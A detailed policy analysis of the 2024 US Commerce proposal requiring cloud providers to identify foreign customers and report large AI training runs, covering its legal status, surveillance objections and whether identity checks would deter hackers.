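# Mandatory identification of cloud computing customers and the surveillance objection

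## What would the 2024 Commerce proposal have made cloud companies do?

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) companies rent out processing power, storage or networks on which customers run software of their choice. A customer might rent part of one machine to host a website, or thousands of specialised chips to train an AI model. Customers have usually had to reveal little about themselves to sign up. When the US Commerce Department asked about sign-up practices in 2021, commenters said that these varied but that providers normally required an email address and a means of payment. Know your customer (KYC) rules, which governments first developed for banks, require a business to establish who a customer is before or while serving them. In January 2024 Commerce proposed a version of this requirement for cloud infrastructure, aimed at foreign customers, and a separate requirement to report foreigners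 who train large AI models.

The proposal is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a notice of proposed rulemaking from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that also administers export controls. The bureau first argues that hackers abroad rent American servers to steal data, spy, and threaten critical infrastructure. Rentals are short and easy to replace, so an attacker can abandon one server and take another before investigators catch up. Some attackers rent through foreign resellers of American cloud services, which may not track who their customers are, so legal process may fail to identify the attacker. The bureau's newer concern is that the same people could rent enough computing power to train AI models that automate their attacks.

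### Two executive orders

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. The order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. Section 1 directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify foreign account holders' identities and keep records on them, and allowed the secretary to exempt providers with good security practices. Section 2 concerned the power to cut off foreign users. Commerce asked the public in September 2021 how to carry out the order and received 21 comments. Many commenters supported broad record-keeping, others wanted each provider to fit its checks to its own risks, and some predicted that capable hackers would get around any identity check.

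President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, issued on 30 October 2023, added two more duties. Providers would have to report to Commerce when a foreign person used their services to train a large AI model that could be used in cyberattacks, and make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities too. The 2024 proposal combined the duties from both orders, and comments were due by 29 April 2024.

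### Who counts as a provider

Any US person offering any IaaS product would have counted as a provider, regardless of size. A small hosting firm could have written a simpler customer identification procedure than a large one, but it would still have needed one. American resellers would also have counted as providers, though they could have adopted the procedures of the company they bought from. The definition excluded foreign subsidiaries of American companies, as commenters had urged in 2021, but included foreign branches.

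The proposal covered free trials, virtual private servers (shares of one physical machine, which software divides among several customers) and "bare-metal" servers, where one customer gets the whole machine. In its preamble, the bureau also included content delivery networks, which keep copies of a website close to its visitors, proxy services, which relay traffic, and domain name resolution, which turns a site's name into a numerical address. That reading is hard to reconcile with the definition, which covers services on which customers can run software that is not predefined, because proxy customers typically run nothing on the proxy. The proposal excluded domain name registration because a registrar supplies no computing resource.

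### Telling American customers from foreign ones

Each provider would have had to maintain a customer identification program, a written procedure for collecting, verifying and keeping customers' identity details. The provider would first have had to determine whether each customer was a US person. The proposal's definition covered any citizen, lawful permanent resident or entity organised under US law, and also "any person located in the United States", so a French student in Boston would have counted. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the rest of the rule would not have applied to the account. A beneficial owner was an individual who owned at least 25% of a customer company or exercised "substantial control" over it. The bureau left the meaning of "substantial control" open for comment.

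The proposal's preamble and rule text differ on what Americans would have had to show to be exempt. According to the preamble, providers would collect basic details from every customer but would not need to verify Americans' identities. The rule text requires the full list of details only from foreigners, but it also requires providers to use "reasonable due diligence" to find out the true identity of anyone claiming to be a US person. It exempts an account only after the provider has confirmed that status through the checks it uses for foreign customers. Ticking a box marked "US citizen" would hardly count as due diligence, so Americans would have had to identify themselves to some degree to qualify for the exemption.

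Providers would largely have decided how thoroughly to verify a customer's identity. The bureau did not name any document that would be sufficient proof, and it declined to require national identification numbers, which it considered unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

### The file on a foreign customer

From a foreign individual, the provider would have collected:

- full legal name, street address and the places from which the customer would use the service;
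- means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet address;
- email address and telephone number;
- the internet protocol (IP) addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access.

A company would also have had to give its trading names, principal place of business, jurisdiction of incorporation and the names of its beneficial owners. Foreign beneficial owners would have had to go through the same identification as the customer. A customer would have provided most of these details once, but the IP record would have grown for as long as the account was open, showing when and from where somebody used it.

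The provider would then have had to verify the customer's identity before opening the account, using documents, other methods of its choosing, or both, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Its program would have had to include rules for customers it could not verify, covering when the provider would refuse an account, what restricted or closely monitored use it might allow while it kept trying, and when it would close the account. The program would also have had to offer these customers some redress. Providers would have had to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, protect them with encryption or something similar, and limit access to employees who needed to see them.

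Providers would have kept these files in case law enforcement requested them. Each year, they would have sent Commerce a certification describing their verification methods and their tools for detecting malicious activity and large AI training runs. It would also have listed their foreign resellers, their total number of customers, and the number of foreign accounts they could not verify, with a plan and timeline for each. If Commerce asked for the written program itself, the provider would have had ten calendar days to submit it. Under IEEPA, violators would have faced a civil fine of up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations would have carried a criminal fine of up to $1 million or, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

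### Resellers and the training report

A foreign reseller is a foreign person who buys a US provider's cloud services and resells them. Commerce has little direct power over such resellers, so the proposal would have regulated them through the US provider. The provider could have dealt only with foreign resellers that ran customer identification programs to the same standard as its own, and it would have had to certify those programs to Commerce every year. If it received evidence that a reseller had no working program or was making no good-faith effort to prevent abuse, it would have had to take steps to close the reseller's account. If it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have had 30 calendar days to end the relationship.

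The training report was different because it would have sent customer details straight to the government. A provider would have had to file one whenever it had "knowledge" of a transaction by or for a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid reporting by choosing not to find out. In one of the Bureau of Industry and Security's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits. The American company must report if it has reason to believe that the credits will go towards training such a model. In another example, a training job starts below the threshold and crosses it after a change of plan, which makes it reportable from then on.

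The text of the proposed rule sets no threshold for compute, the computing power used to train or run models. Commerce would have published the technical conditions later and updated them as the technology changed.

The proposal gave the provider 15 calendar days to file a report. A reseller had 15 days to report to its American supplier, which had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. Each report had to include the customer's identity, payment and IP details, and facts about the training run: the estimated number of computing operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip, how the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) were protected, and certain security incidents from the previous four years. Commerce could ask follow-up questions, which had to be answered within 15 days. The procedure did not require a subpoena or court order, which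 is why it conflicts with the Stored Communications Act (SCA), the 1986 law that restricts what customer records providers may give the government.

### Cutting off access, and the way out of the checks

The proposal's two "special measures" came from the 2021 order. The first would have let the secretary prohibit or set conditions on accounts for foreign persons in a particular country, after finding that a significant number of people there offered or obtained American cloud services for malicious use. Because this would have affected innocent customers too, the secretary had to weigh the harm to legitimate business before acting. The second would have applied to a particular foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. Both required consultation with other departments and a written determination, and both would have lapsed after 365 days unless the secretary extended them. The proposal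 is inconsistent about timing, since the preamble has a measure taking effect 30 days after publication while the rule text gives providers at least 180 days.

A provider could get an exemption from the identification program by persuading the secretary that it ran a good abuse-prevention program, one that watched for and responded to warning signs such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity. Voluntary cooperation with law enforcement and membership of an industry consortium for sharing threat data counted in an applicant's favour. The secretary could revoke the exemption at any time, and exempt providers still had to file the training report.

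### Two customers compared

Suppose a baker in Ohio, the sole owner of her business, rents a small virtual server for her shop's website. A company in Lisbon rents several thousand AI chips from the same provider to train a model that meets Commerce's technical conditions. Its two founders live in Portugal and own 40% each, an outside investor owns 20%, and a salaried chief executive owns nothing. The founders are beneficial owners because of their shareholdings, and the chief executive presumably is one because of substantial control. The provider would not have to record the investor unless he controls the company in some other way.

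| | Baker in Ohio | Company in Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| Asked at sign-up | Whatever the provider's own procedure needs to establish that she is a US person | Names, addresses, places of use, payment details, email and telephone, for the company and its beneficial owners |
| Checked | Her claim to be a US person, with due diligence on her identity | The identity of the company and its beneficial owners, before the account opens |
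| Kept | No fixed period, and no duty to delete | All of the above, the method and result of the checks, and the log of IP addresses, for at least two years after closure or last use |
| Sent to Commerce | Nothing about her individually; she is one unit in the provider's customer total | A training report within 15 days, with identity, payment and IP details and the facts of the training run |

If a cousin in Toronto bought 30% of the bakery, the account would have a foreign beneficial owner, and the provider would have to collect, verify and keep the cousin's details. A cousin living in Ohio would not trigger that requirement. If the Lisbon company rented the same chips to simulate weather by conventional methods, the provider would keep the same identity records but would have no training run to report. If the company bought through a foreign reseller on 1 March, the reseller's report would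 be due by 16 March and would have to reach Commerce by the end of the month.

### The legal position in December 2026

None of this is currently binding. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the AI order, on 20 January 2025. Executive Order 13984 appears to remain in force. A White House notice of 24 March 2026, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, extended the underlying emergency for a year. It lists both orders among the steps presidents have taken under that emergency and marks only the AI order as revoked.

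The proposal appears to have been neither finalized nor formally withdrawn. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI law tracker AGORA, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 lists three priorities for the bureau, on AI chip exports, copper tariffs and drones. It does not include a cloud identification rule, though that omission does not withdraw the proposal. The bureau has meanwhile turned to export controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant compute to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries.

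Commerce could in principle still finalise the identity checks, record-keeping and special measures under the 2021 order. That order also mentions "sub-lessees" of cloud services, which might support some checks on resellers' customers. The training report has weaker legal support, because the order that called for it is no longer in force and nothing comparable appears in the bureau's account of the 2021 order. Reviving it would probably take a new presidential order or an act of Congress.

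## What surveillance risks do civil-liberties groups see, and how strong are their objections?

In April 2024, as the comment period closed, civil-liberties groups pointed out that the training report conflicts with the Stored Communications Act (SCA). A new presidential order could not fix that conflict. The groups also objected to the files that providers would keep, and to the danger those files could pose to people with good reason to hide their names. The SCA objection is close to decisive against the training report as drafted. The other objections are legally weaker, and their strength depends on details that Commerce left open.

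### Reporting customers without legal process

The SCA argument comes from Robert Litt, who was general counsel to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence under President Obama, and Richard Salgado, a former Justice Department prosecutor who later directed law enforcement and information security at Google. *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* (Salgado and Litt, 2024) compares two definitions. The SCA covers "remote computing services", meaning "the provision to the public of computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system. The 2024 proposal defines IaaS as a product that provides "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources". Most companies that meet the second definition also meet the first. The SCA forbids them to give the government information about a customer without legal process (a subpoena,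 court order or warrant), unless the customer consents or a narrow exception applies, such as an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The training report had to include such information, so a provider could not have obeyed both the rule and the statute.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a non-profit that works on digital privacy, reached the same conclusion in its comment to Commerce. CDT added that the IP addresses in the reports may have even stronger protection, because the government may need a court order, not just a subpoena, to get them. The SCA protects a provider's customers whatever their nationality, so it applies even though the reports would concern only foreigners.

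Neither a regulation nor an executive order can override an act of Congress, so the Department of Commerce would have to rely on another statute. It based the proposal on IEEPA, the emergency-powers law behind both executive orders, and on the National Emergencies Act, among other laws. Salgado and Litt reply that when two statutes conflict, courts ordinarily follow the later and more specific one. IEEPA dates from 1977 and covers foreign transactions in general, while the SCA dates from 1986 and specifically covers these records. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress also added an exception to the SCA for emergencies involving imminent death or injury, but it did not add one for emergencies that a president declares.

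Salgado and Litt acknowledged that Commerce might have an explanation but found none in the proposal or its preamble. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) makes the same complaint on behalf of a coalition of technology companies, human-rights groups, academics and investors. Agencies usually answer such comments when they issue a final rule, but Commerce appears never to have issued one. Commerce's best argument probably rests on a clause in IEEPA that lets the president require people to provide reports on the transactions the act covers. That clause makes IEEPA less general than Salgado and Litt suggest. But it does not mention communications providers, and courts are reluctant to conclude that one statute implicitly suspends the protections of another.

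Providers might get around the problem by making every customer consent to the reports at sign-up. The proposal did not include this step, and it might not have worked. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a law-journal article on government oversight of AI computing, found courts divided over whether accepting a provider's terms of service counts as consent to a search. The article addressed the Fourth Amendment, but the same doubt arises under the SCA, since consent means little if the government has told every provider to demand it.

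CDT also found the reporting duty too vague. The duty applied to models with "potential capabilities that could be used" in malicious cyber activity, and the proposal's examples of such activity included social engineering and spreading misinformation. CDT pointed out that almost any system that generates text could help with those. Commerce had not yet published the technical conditions, so nobody could tell how many customers the duty would affect.

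According to CDT, the government can already get customer records lawfully, with a subpoena in a criminal investigation or a national security letter in a terrorism or espionage case. Both require an investigation, whereas the training report was supposed to alert Commerce to training runs that nobody was investigating yet, so subpoenas would not replace it. CDT asked Commerce to drop the report or limit it to providers outside the SCA, and failing that to explain in detail how the report complied with the act. On CDT's reading of the law, that limit would exempt most cloud companies. Congress could resolve the conflict by writing an exception into the SCA, but customers who had given no cause for suspicion would then lose the protection that legal process now gives them.

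### The files that providers would keep

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) found that the record-keeping would not violate the Stored Communications Act, because the provider would keep the files until the government used legal process to obtain them. CDT also supported the aim of stopping foreign attackers from exploiting American servers. Its objections here concern privacy, and it asked Commerce to amend the rule rather than withdraw it.

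One objection concerns how Americans would prove that they are American. CDT expected providers to ask for documents, but few are sufficient: a US passport, a green card and possibly a birth certificate. A driver's licence is not, because foreign visitors can get one. However, CDT's account omits that the proposal also included anyone located in the United States, so evidence of where a customer lived might have been enough. Even so, with no list of acceptable evidence and large fines for getting a customer's status wrong, a provider would have good reason to ask for a passport.

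CDT also expected many providers to keep copies of these documents in case an auditor wanted proof. The Global Network Initiative pointed to a provision that might expose designated senior managers to personal liability, which would make providers even more cautious. The proposal did not require providers to delete Americans' documents, so CDT asked Commerce to list the acceptable evidence and require providers to destroy it promptly after confirming the customer's status. The government would lose little, since it has no further use under the rule for an exempt customer's passport.

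CDT called the two-year retention of foreign customers' files disproportionate because it applied to every such customer, even without any sign of abuse. It also warned that the files would attract some of the same attackers the rule was supposed to deter. The proposal's requirements for encryption and limited staff access would reduce that risk. Lu notes that providers already collect much of the information routinely, including names, payment details and IP addresses. The rule would have added verified identities and the names of companies' owners, and linked both to a record of every connection. Anyone who stole such a file could tell fairly reliably who runs which server. Banks must keep identification records for longer, five years after an account closes, but they could hardly do business without knowing whose money they hold. A hosting company can rent out a server knowing only the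 customer's email address.

The two-year period may also conflict with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which in many circumstances requires companies to delete personal data they are not using. The GDPR lets a company keep data to meet a legal obligation, but only one under EU or member-state law, so an American regulation would not qualify. A provider could cite its own interest in preventing abuse, but it would be hard to justify keeping every customer's data for two years on that basis. It is unclear how often the conflict would arise, because a European customer may well have its contract with an American company's foreign subsidiary, which the proposal did not treat as a provider. If Commerce treated the subsidiary as a foreign reseller, however, the same duties would apply. CDT asked for a smaller set of data and a shorter period, without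 specifying either.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), an industry group, objected to the record-keeping on other grounds, arguing that Commerce has no authority to make providers collect and keep data on transactions that involve only Americans. The argument has a basis, because IEEPA concerns dealings in which a foreigner has some interest. Commerce could answer that a provider cannot identify its foreign customers without asking every customer for some information. That justifies a question at sign-up, but it is a much weaker reason for keeping records on the Americans who answer.

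### Customers who need anonymity

The proposal would have required a dissident abroad to give a verified name and address to rent an American server, and the provider to log each visit to the account. The Global Network Initiative warned of harm to civil-society organisations and marginalised people around the world, and expected governments to order providers to hand over the stored data. A foreign government that wants to know who runs an opposition website could also press for the data if the provider has staff or business in its territory. CDT was concerned about Americans too, and named journalists, dissidents and business people who often travel abroad as especially vulnerable to abuse. The Consumer Choice Center, a consumer group, treats the identity checks as a threat to free speech online in its comment *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk*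 (2024).

The proposal would have required cloud companies to identify the people who rent servers, a much smaller group than the people who use them. A journalist who writes on a blogging platform is the platform's customer, so the cloud company hosting it would have had to identify only the platform. The risk therefore falls mainly on people and organizations that run their own systems, such as an exiled newspaper or a volunteer who operates a relay for others. The preamble's inclusion of proxy services and content delivery networks matters a good deal to them, because small news sites use delivery networks to stay online when somebody floods them with traffic, and proxies help readers get around censorship.

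Cloud customers are also already less anonymous than the objection implies. A card payment usually identifies the payer, and providers can already log IP addresses. The few customers who conceal their identity when they pay and connect would have the most to lose. Some of them might have found a provider exempt from the identity checks, but they could not have counted on the exemption lasting. CDT cites no case in which similar records exposed a dissident or a journalist, so the likelihood of such harm is a matter of judgement. Its severity is easier to assess, because a single disclosure could be enough to get someone arrested.

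### What the Constitution protects

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, but most of the people in these files could not invoke it. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to American agents' search of a foreigner's homes in Mexico, and courts have generally not extended its protection to foreigners abroad who lack substantial ties to the United States. The constitutional argument matters mainly for providers and for the people in the United States whom they would have to screen.

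KYC rules and the main precedents come from banking. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act, which made banks keep customer records and report certain large transactions. The Court reasoned that making a bank keep a record was not a search, because the government still needed legal process to see it. The Court also rejected the banks' challenge to the reports on large cash transactions, but it did not decide whether depositors could object to them, because the depositors in the case had not shown that they made any such transactions.

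Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the Court held that a depositor had no reasonable expectation of privacy in checks and deposit slips at his bank, because he had voluntarily given the bank the information and taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the telephone numbers a person dials. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine, and on its face it covers most of what the 2024 proposal would have collected.

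The Supreme Court set a limit in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), when it held that police conduct a search if they obtain seven days of records showing which cell towers a phone has used. It said that such records reveal far more than a deposit slip, and that nobody really chooses to share them, because modern life requires a phone. The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a credit union robbery had obtained location data on phones near the scene from Google, whose Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. The Court held that obtaining even two hours of this data was a search. The government had argued that users chose to switch the service on, but the majority replied that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users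 do".

*Chatrie* left *Miller* in place, and the majority repeated *Carpenter*'s distinction between location data and bank records. Justice Alito, in dissent, asked what justifies that distinction when card payments can reveal a person's politics, religion and medical care. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, would drop the third-party doctrine and ask whether the data are the person's own property. The boundary between protected and unprotected records is therefore less settled than when Lu analysed compute monitoring in 2025, and the consequences depend on the kind of record.

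Lu concluded that the Fourth Amendment probably does not protect identity and payment details, or usage data such as how much compute a customer bought and when. *Chatrie* gives little reason to revise that conclusion for identity and payment details, because a name and a card number are much more like a deposit slip than a map of someone's movements. The SCA protects customers' identity and payment details better than the Constitution does.

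The log of IP addresses is a harder case. Several federal appeals courts have found no reasonable expectation of privacy in an IP address. Lu notes that one of them distinguished IP data from cell-tower records because a user has to do something to generate IP data. That reasoning looks weaker now that the Supreme Court, in *Chatrie*, has refused to treat switching on a phone feature as a decision to share one's location. But *Chatrie* concerns phone location, and an IP address usually gives a much rougher position. The proposal's log, though, would have run for the life of the account, even for an American with a foreign co-owner. A challenge to warrantless access to such a log has a better chance than before June 2026, but probably still not a good one.

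Lu expected courts to protect customers' content, including their files, training data and models, especially when customers encrypt it. The Supreme Court has since described emails and documents on a company's servers as property that users reasonably regard as their own. The 2024 proposal would not have required providers to report content, but it would have required them to report models according to their capabilities, which they may be unable to judge without looking at customers' data. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell "confidential computing", which isolates data in the hardware so that even the provider cannot read it during processing. Lu argues that forcing them to build a way in would probably violate the First Amendment by compelling them to write code that contradicts their own promises of privacy. A duty to report facts, such as a name or the date of a training run, would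 probably be constitutional, but a duty to judge whether a model could be used maliciously is more doubtful because it requires an opinion.

Lu also considered whether the rule would turn providers into government agents, which would subject their searches to the Fourth Amendment. Federal law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material they find but doesn't require them to look for it, and several appeals courts have held that platforms that search voluntarily are not government agents. Lu thought the 2024 proposal was similar because providers would report only what they knew. That may be too generous, because the proposal defines knowledge broadly and would require providers to describe their detection tools to Commerce each year. A provider that began scanning its customers' work to satisfy Commerce would find it hard to claim that it had its own business reason for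 doing so.

### Foreign governments and American access

European institutions were worried about American access to data long before 2024. The CLOUD Act of 2018 confirmed that American providers must produce data they control in response to valid legal process, even if they store it abroad. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, finding that American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. Those disputes concern far more revealing material than sign-up details. Under the GDPR, a foreign authority's demand for personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, though a company may sometimes have other grounds for a transfer. A training report about a European customer could have raised that problem whenever it named an individual.

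The report would also have given the American department that runs export controls details of foreign companies' training plans, chips and security. A government trying to build its own AI industry could reasonably object to this even if no individual's privacy was at stake. The secretary's power to restrict cloud accounts for a whole country would have given it another reason to want suppliers outside American control. Foreign companies can already choose such suppliers, but CDT warned that customers who left American providers might end up with less secure ones.

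## Would identity checks stop foreign hackers, and what would they cost?

This loss of privacy would be easier to accept if the checks stopped attacks. The Commerce Department expected them to make it harder for foreign hackers to rent American servers, and to give investigators a record of those who rented them anyway. The second benefit is more plausible than the first, but Commerce could not put a figure on either. The industry also asserts a good deal of its case against the checks without supporting it.

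### Why hackers rent American servers

Foreign hackers rent servers in the United States partly to make their traffic look domestic. In July 2018 a US grand jury indicted twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, for hacking Democratic Party organisations in 2016. According to the indictment, the officers leased a server in Arizona to control their malware and moved stolen files to a leased computer in Illinois. They paid for infrastructure mainly in bitcoin, gave false names and addresses, and used hundreds of email accounts, sometimes a new one for each purchase.

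A provider that checked documents would probably have rejected an invented name. Under the 2024 proposal, it would also have kept the bitcoin wallet address and a log of connections, and either might have linked one purchase to the next. But the GRU could have used stolen identities or rented servers elsewhere.

The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a panel of industry executives, told the president in *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) that investigators struggle to keep up with attackers who change servers quickly, because legal process can take longer than the whole operation. Law enforcement officials told the committee that foreign resellers were a key problem, because some criminals seek out those that ask for the least identification. If a reseller has no presence in the United States, investigators must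 request its records through a foreign government, and some governments offer no workable route. The committee also heard that the checks then under discussion did not clearly cover resellers' customers. The 2024 proposal largely answered that objection by making American providers responsible for their foreign resellers' checks.

Providers may not screen customers enough if left to themselves. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comments on the Advanced Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking*, a response to Commerce's 2021 request for views, argues that providers may profit from anonymous accounts without bearing the full harm of attacks launched from them. The center therefore supported basic identity checks at sign-up and a duty to repeat them later, but it wanted providers to choose the technology and warned that overly broad rules could keep new firms out of the market.

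NSTAC replies in effect that providers already have reasons to act, since abusive customers often fail to pay and damage a company's reputation. But NSTAC also writes in its report that providers have a reason not to look for abuse, because finding it may attract lawsuits or unwelcome attention from regulators. The center's argument therefore has some merit, especially for small providers, but it supports a duty to detect abuse just as well as a duty to check identities.

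### Ways around the checks

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents mostly small and medium-sized internet firms such as hosting companies and domain registrars, told the Commerce Department that determined attackers would use stolen identities. Voci (2024) argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such attackers can easily falsify or conceal their identities. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, adds that they could hide behind shell companies or buy accounts that had already passed the checks. A market for such accounts exists, and *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services*, a project page from the Institute for Security and Technology, also a think tank, describes a thriving criminal trade in stolen cloud credentials, often for accounts their owners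 no longer use.

All three filings cite NSTAC's finding that identity checks "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign hackers, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The finding is an informed judgement, based on briefings, by people whose companies would have had to pay for the checks. NSTAC received no rigorous study of policies that try to separate foreign abusers from domestic ones, and it found that nobody had properly documented how common the abuse was. One government official told the committee there was no data on whether identity checks would be useful.

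Some sophisticated attackers have used alternatives to rented cloud servers. In 2024 the US authorities disrupted two networks of hijacked devices, as Kelly and Saade recount in *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* (2025). Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, controlled one made up of hundreds of home and small-office routers, and Chinese state-sponsored hackers ran the other on more than 200,000 routers, cameras and storage devices. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation points to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that used valid accounts to enter the networks of American infrastructure operators and kept its access to some of them for at least five years. Checking the identity of cloud customers wouldn't stop hackers from using hijacked routers. But these cases don't show that the alternatives are as cheap or convenient as renting a server.

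The proposal also exempted Americans from the full checks, so a foreign hacker could avoid them by posing as an American. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024) predicted that attackers would recruit Americans to sign up for them, or invent American customers and connect from American IP addresses. Commerce could make this harder by verifying Americans as thoroughly as foreigners, but that would greatly increase the loss of privacy and strain its legal authority, which concerns foreign dealings.

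The checks would probably have done little against the state hackers who worried the government most. The institute expected the checks to be a "mere inconvenience" to sophisticated state hackers. They would probably have stopped some crude abuse, because less capable criminals would have needed another convincing identity each time a provider closed an account. They would probably also have helped with some investigations, since even a false identity can help investigators if the attacker reuses it or pays for several accounts from the same wallet.

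### What compliance would cost

Commerce estimated that the proposal would cost providers between about $271,000 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because Commerce did not know how many companies would be affected. The low estimate is based on a core group of 25 firms and the high one on 1,837, a figure Commerce drew from industries that resell cloud services. The coalition considers even 1,837 too low, since the census category that best fits the proposal contains more than 17,000 firms.

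| | Bureau of Industry and Security | Internet Infrastructure Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Firms affected | 25 to 1,837 | Potentially over 17,000 |
| Setting up a program | 80 hours of a manager's time, or $9,440 | At least a year of engineering and upwards of $1 million for a smaller company, by one member's estimate |
| New accounts to check, per firm per year | 100 to 1,000 | Far more, but no figure per firm |
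| One identity check | 20 minutes, or $39 | $500 to $4,500, from a survey of banks |
| Total per year | $271,000 to $171.7 million | No figure |

The low estimate is hard to believe. The Bureau of Industry and Security says four large companies dominate the market, yet this estimate assumes each provider would have only 100 new accounts a year to check. Its tables also include only managers' and lawyers' time. They omit the work of rebuilding a sign-up system, connecting it to an identity-verification service and storing the documents securely, which the coalition expects to be the main expense for a small host.

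The coalition's figures have problems too. Its $1 million estimate comes from a single unnamed member. The census category covers data processing as well as hosting, so some of the 17,000 firms presumably rent out no servers. The coalition also cites the world's roughly 200 million active websites to suggest how many accounts providers would have to check, but that figure counts existing sites, many of which have no American host. The bureau's high estimate is about $93,000 per firm per year. If all 17,000 firms paid that much, the total would be about $1.6 billion a year, which is probably an upper limit at that cost per firm.

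The expense would burden small hosts most, because much of it is the same whether a company has a hundred customers or a million. The Chamber asked for lighter requirements for small hosts. The bureau had considered exempting small firms altogether but decided against it, because attackers could then use those firms. That reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a rule that drives small hosts out of business would leave customers with fewer providers.

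Industry groups also objected that providers lack the information they would need. For identity details, this is mostly a complaint about cost, since providers can ask customers for them. The objection is stronger for beneficial owners, because providers rarely ask about them today and their shareholdings often appear in no public record. ITIF notes that staff would have to check foreign documents remotely, in many languages, wherever customers had no electronic identity card. The objection is strongest for the training report, because providers generally cannot see what customers run on their machines. The coalition wanted providers to be able to rely on the customer's own statement about a model, which would be practical but would miss customers who lied.

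All three groups predicted that customers would move to foreign providers, but none estimated how many. The nearest thing to evidence is one company's report to NSTAC that another government's KYC rules had significantly hurt its business in that country because customers did not want to supply the extra information. The prediction is plausible for customers who can easily switch, because foreign competitors would have had no equivalent duty. But for a company that has built its systems around one American provider, moving could cost far more than providing identification.

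### What banking shows

Banks' decades of experience with KYC rules are less informative than either side suggests. The coalition's figures come from a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, a company that sells KYC software. Banks reported taking between 31 and 210 days to complete a review. Nearly all had between 500 and 3,000 full-time employees working on KYC, and most carried out 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. These figures reflect investigations of companies with complicated ownership, so they are a poor guide to the cost of checking one person's passport. A cloud provider with many corporate customers might face similar demands, though, because the proposal required it to identify their beneficial owners.

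The effect of the banks' checks is harder to establish. Some financial-sector representatives told NSTAC that they considered their own checks to be of limited use. The committee looked for data to compare the two industries and found none, and Voci knew of no such analysis either. Neither the banks' spending nor these doubts show how much crime the checks have prevented.

The comparison with banks also fails in practical ways. A bank can see who sends money to whom and check those payments against the customer's stated business. A cloud provider usually sees how much computing a customer uses, but not what it is for. Bank rules also follow international standards, so customers have fewer places to escape them, whereas foreign cloud companies generally do not verify identities. Customers also expect to open a cloud account within minutes.

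Kelly and Saade point out that banks not only identify their customers but also assess the risk each one poses and watch for suspicious activity for as long as the account is open. Commerce's 2024 proposal made the identity check the standard requirement and treated abuse monitoring mainly as a way to earn an exemption. The identity check is the part of banking KYC that is least useful without the rest.

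### Watching for abuse instead

The main alternative is for providers to detect abuse from how an account behaves, which many already do in some form. NSTAC describes systems that begin at sign-up by blocking automated registrations and comparing details such as the customer's postal address, telephone number and IP address. If these do not match, the provider may refuse the account. New customers may get only a little computing power until they build trust.

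Once an account is open, providers use software to look for unusual patterns in usage, billing and metadata (information about activity rather than its content). Some companies train machine-learning models on past abusive accounts, then use the models to score new accounts. A provider can also block connections to servers known to control malware, or close the network port that spammers use to send email. When something looks wrong, the provider can limit or suspend the account while staff investigate.

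Unlike identity checks, this approach can catch a hacker who has taken over a legitimate customer's account, and it works the same way whether the abuser is Russian or American. But attackers spread their work across several providers, so each company sees only part of it. Kelly and Saade therefore propose a consortium in which providers exchange warning signs and eventually use federated learning, where each company trains a shared detection model on its own data and passes on what the model has learned but not the data. They conclude that identity checks at enrolment would impose large costs without a matching reduction in risk. Microsoft partly funded their work, and cloud providers made up most of their working group.

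There is also little evidence that monitoring works. NSTAC gives no success rates, and it acknowledges that sophisticated attackers still get through and that smaller providers often lack the tools. The abuse that led to the 2021 order happened while large providers were already using many of these methods. If the lack of measured results counts against identity checks, it also counts against monitoring. The case for monitoring is still stronger, because it lets providers respond to what an attacker does after signing up.

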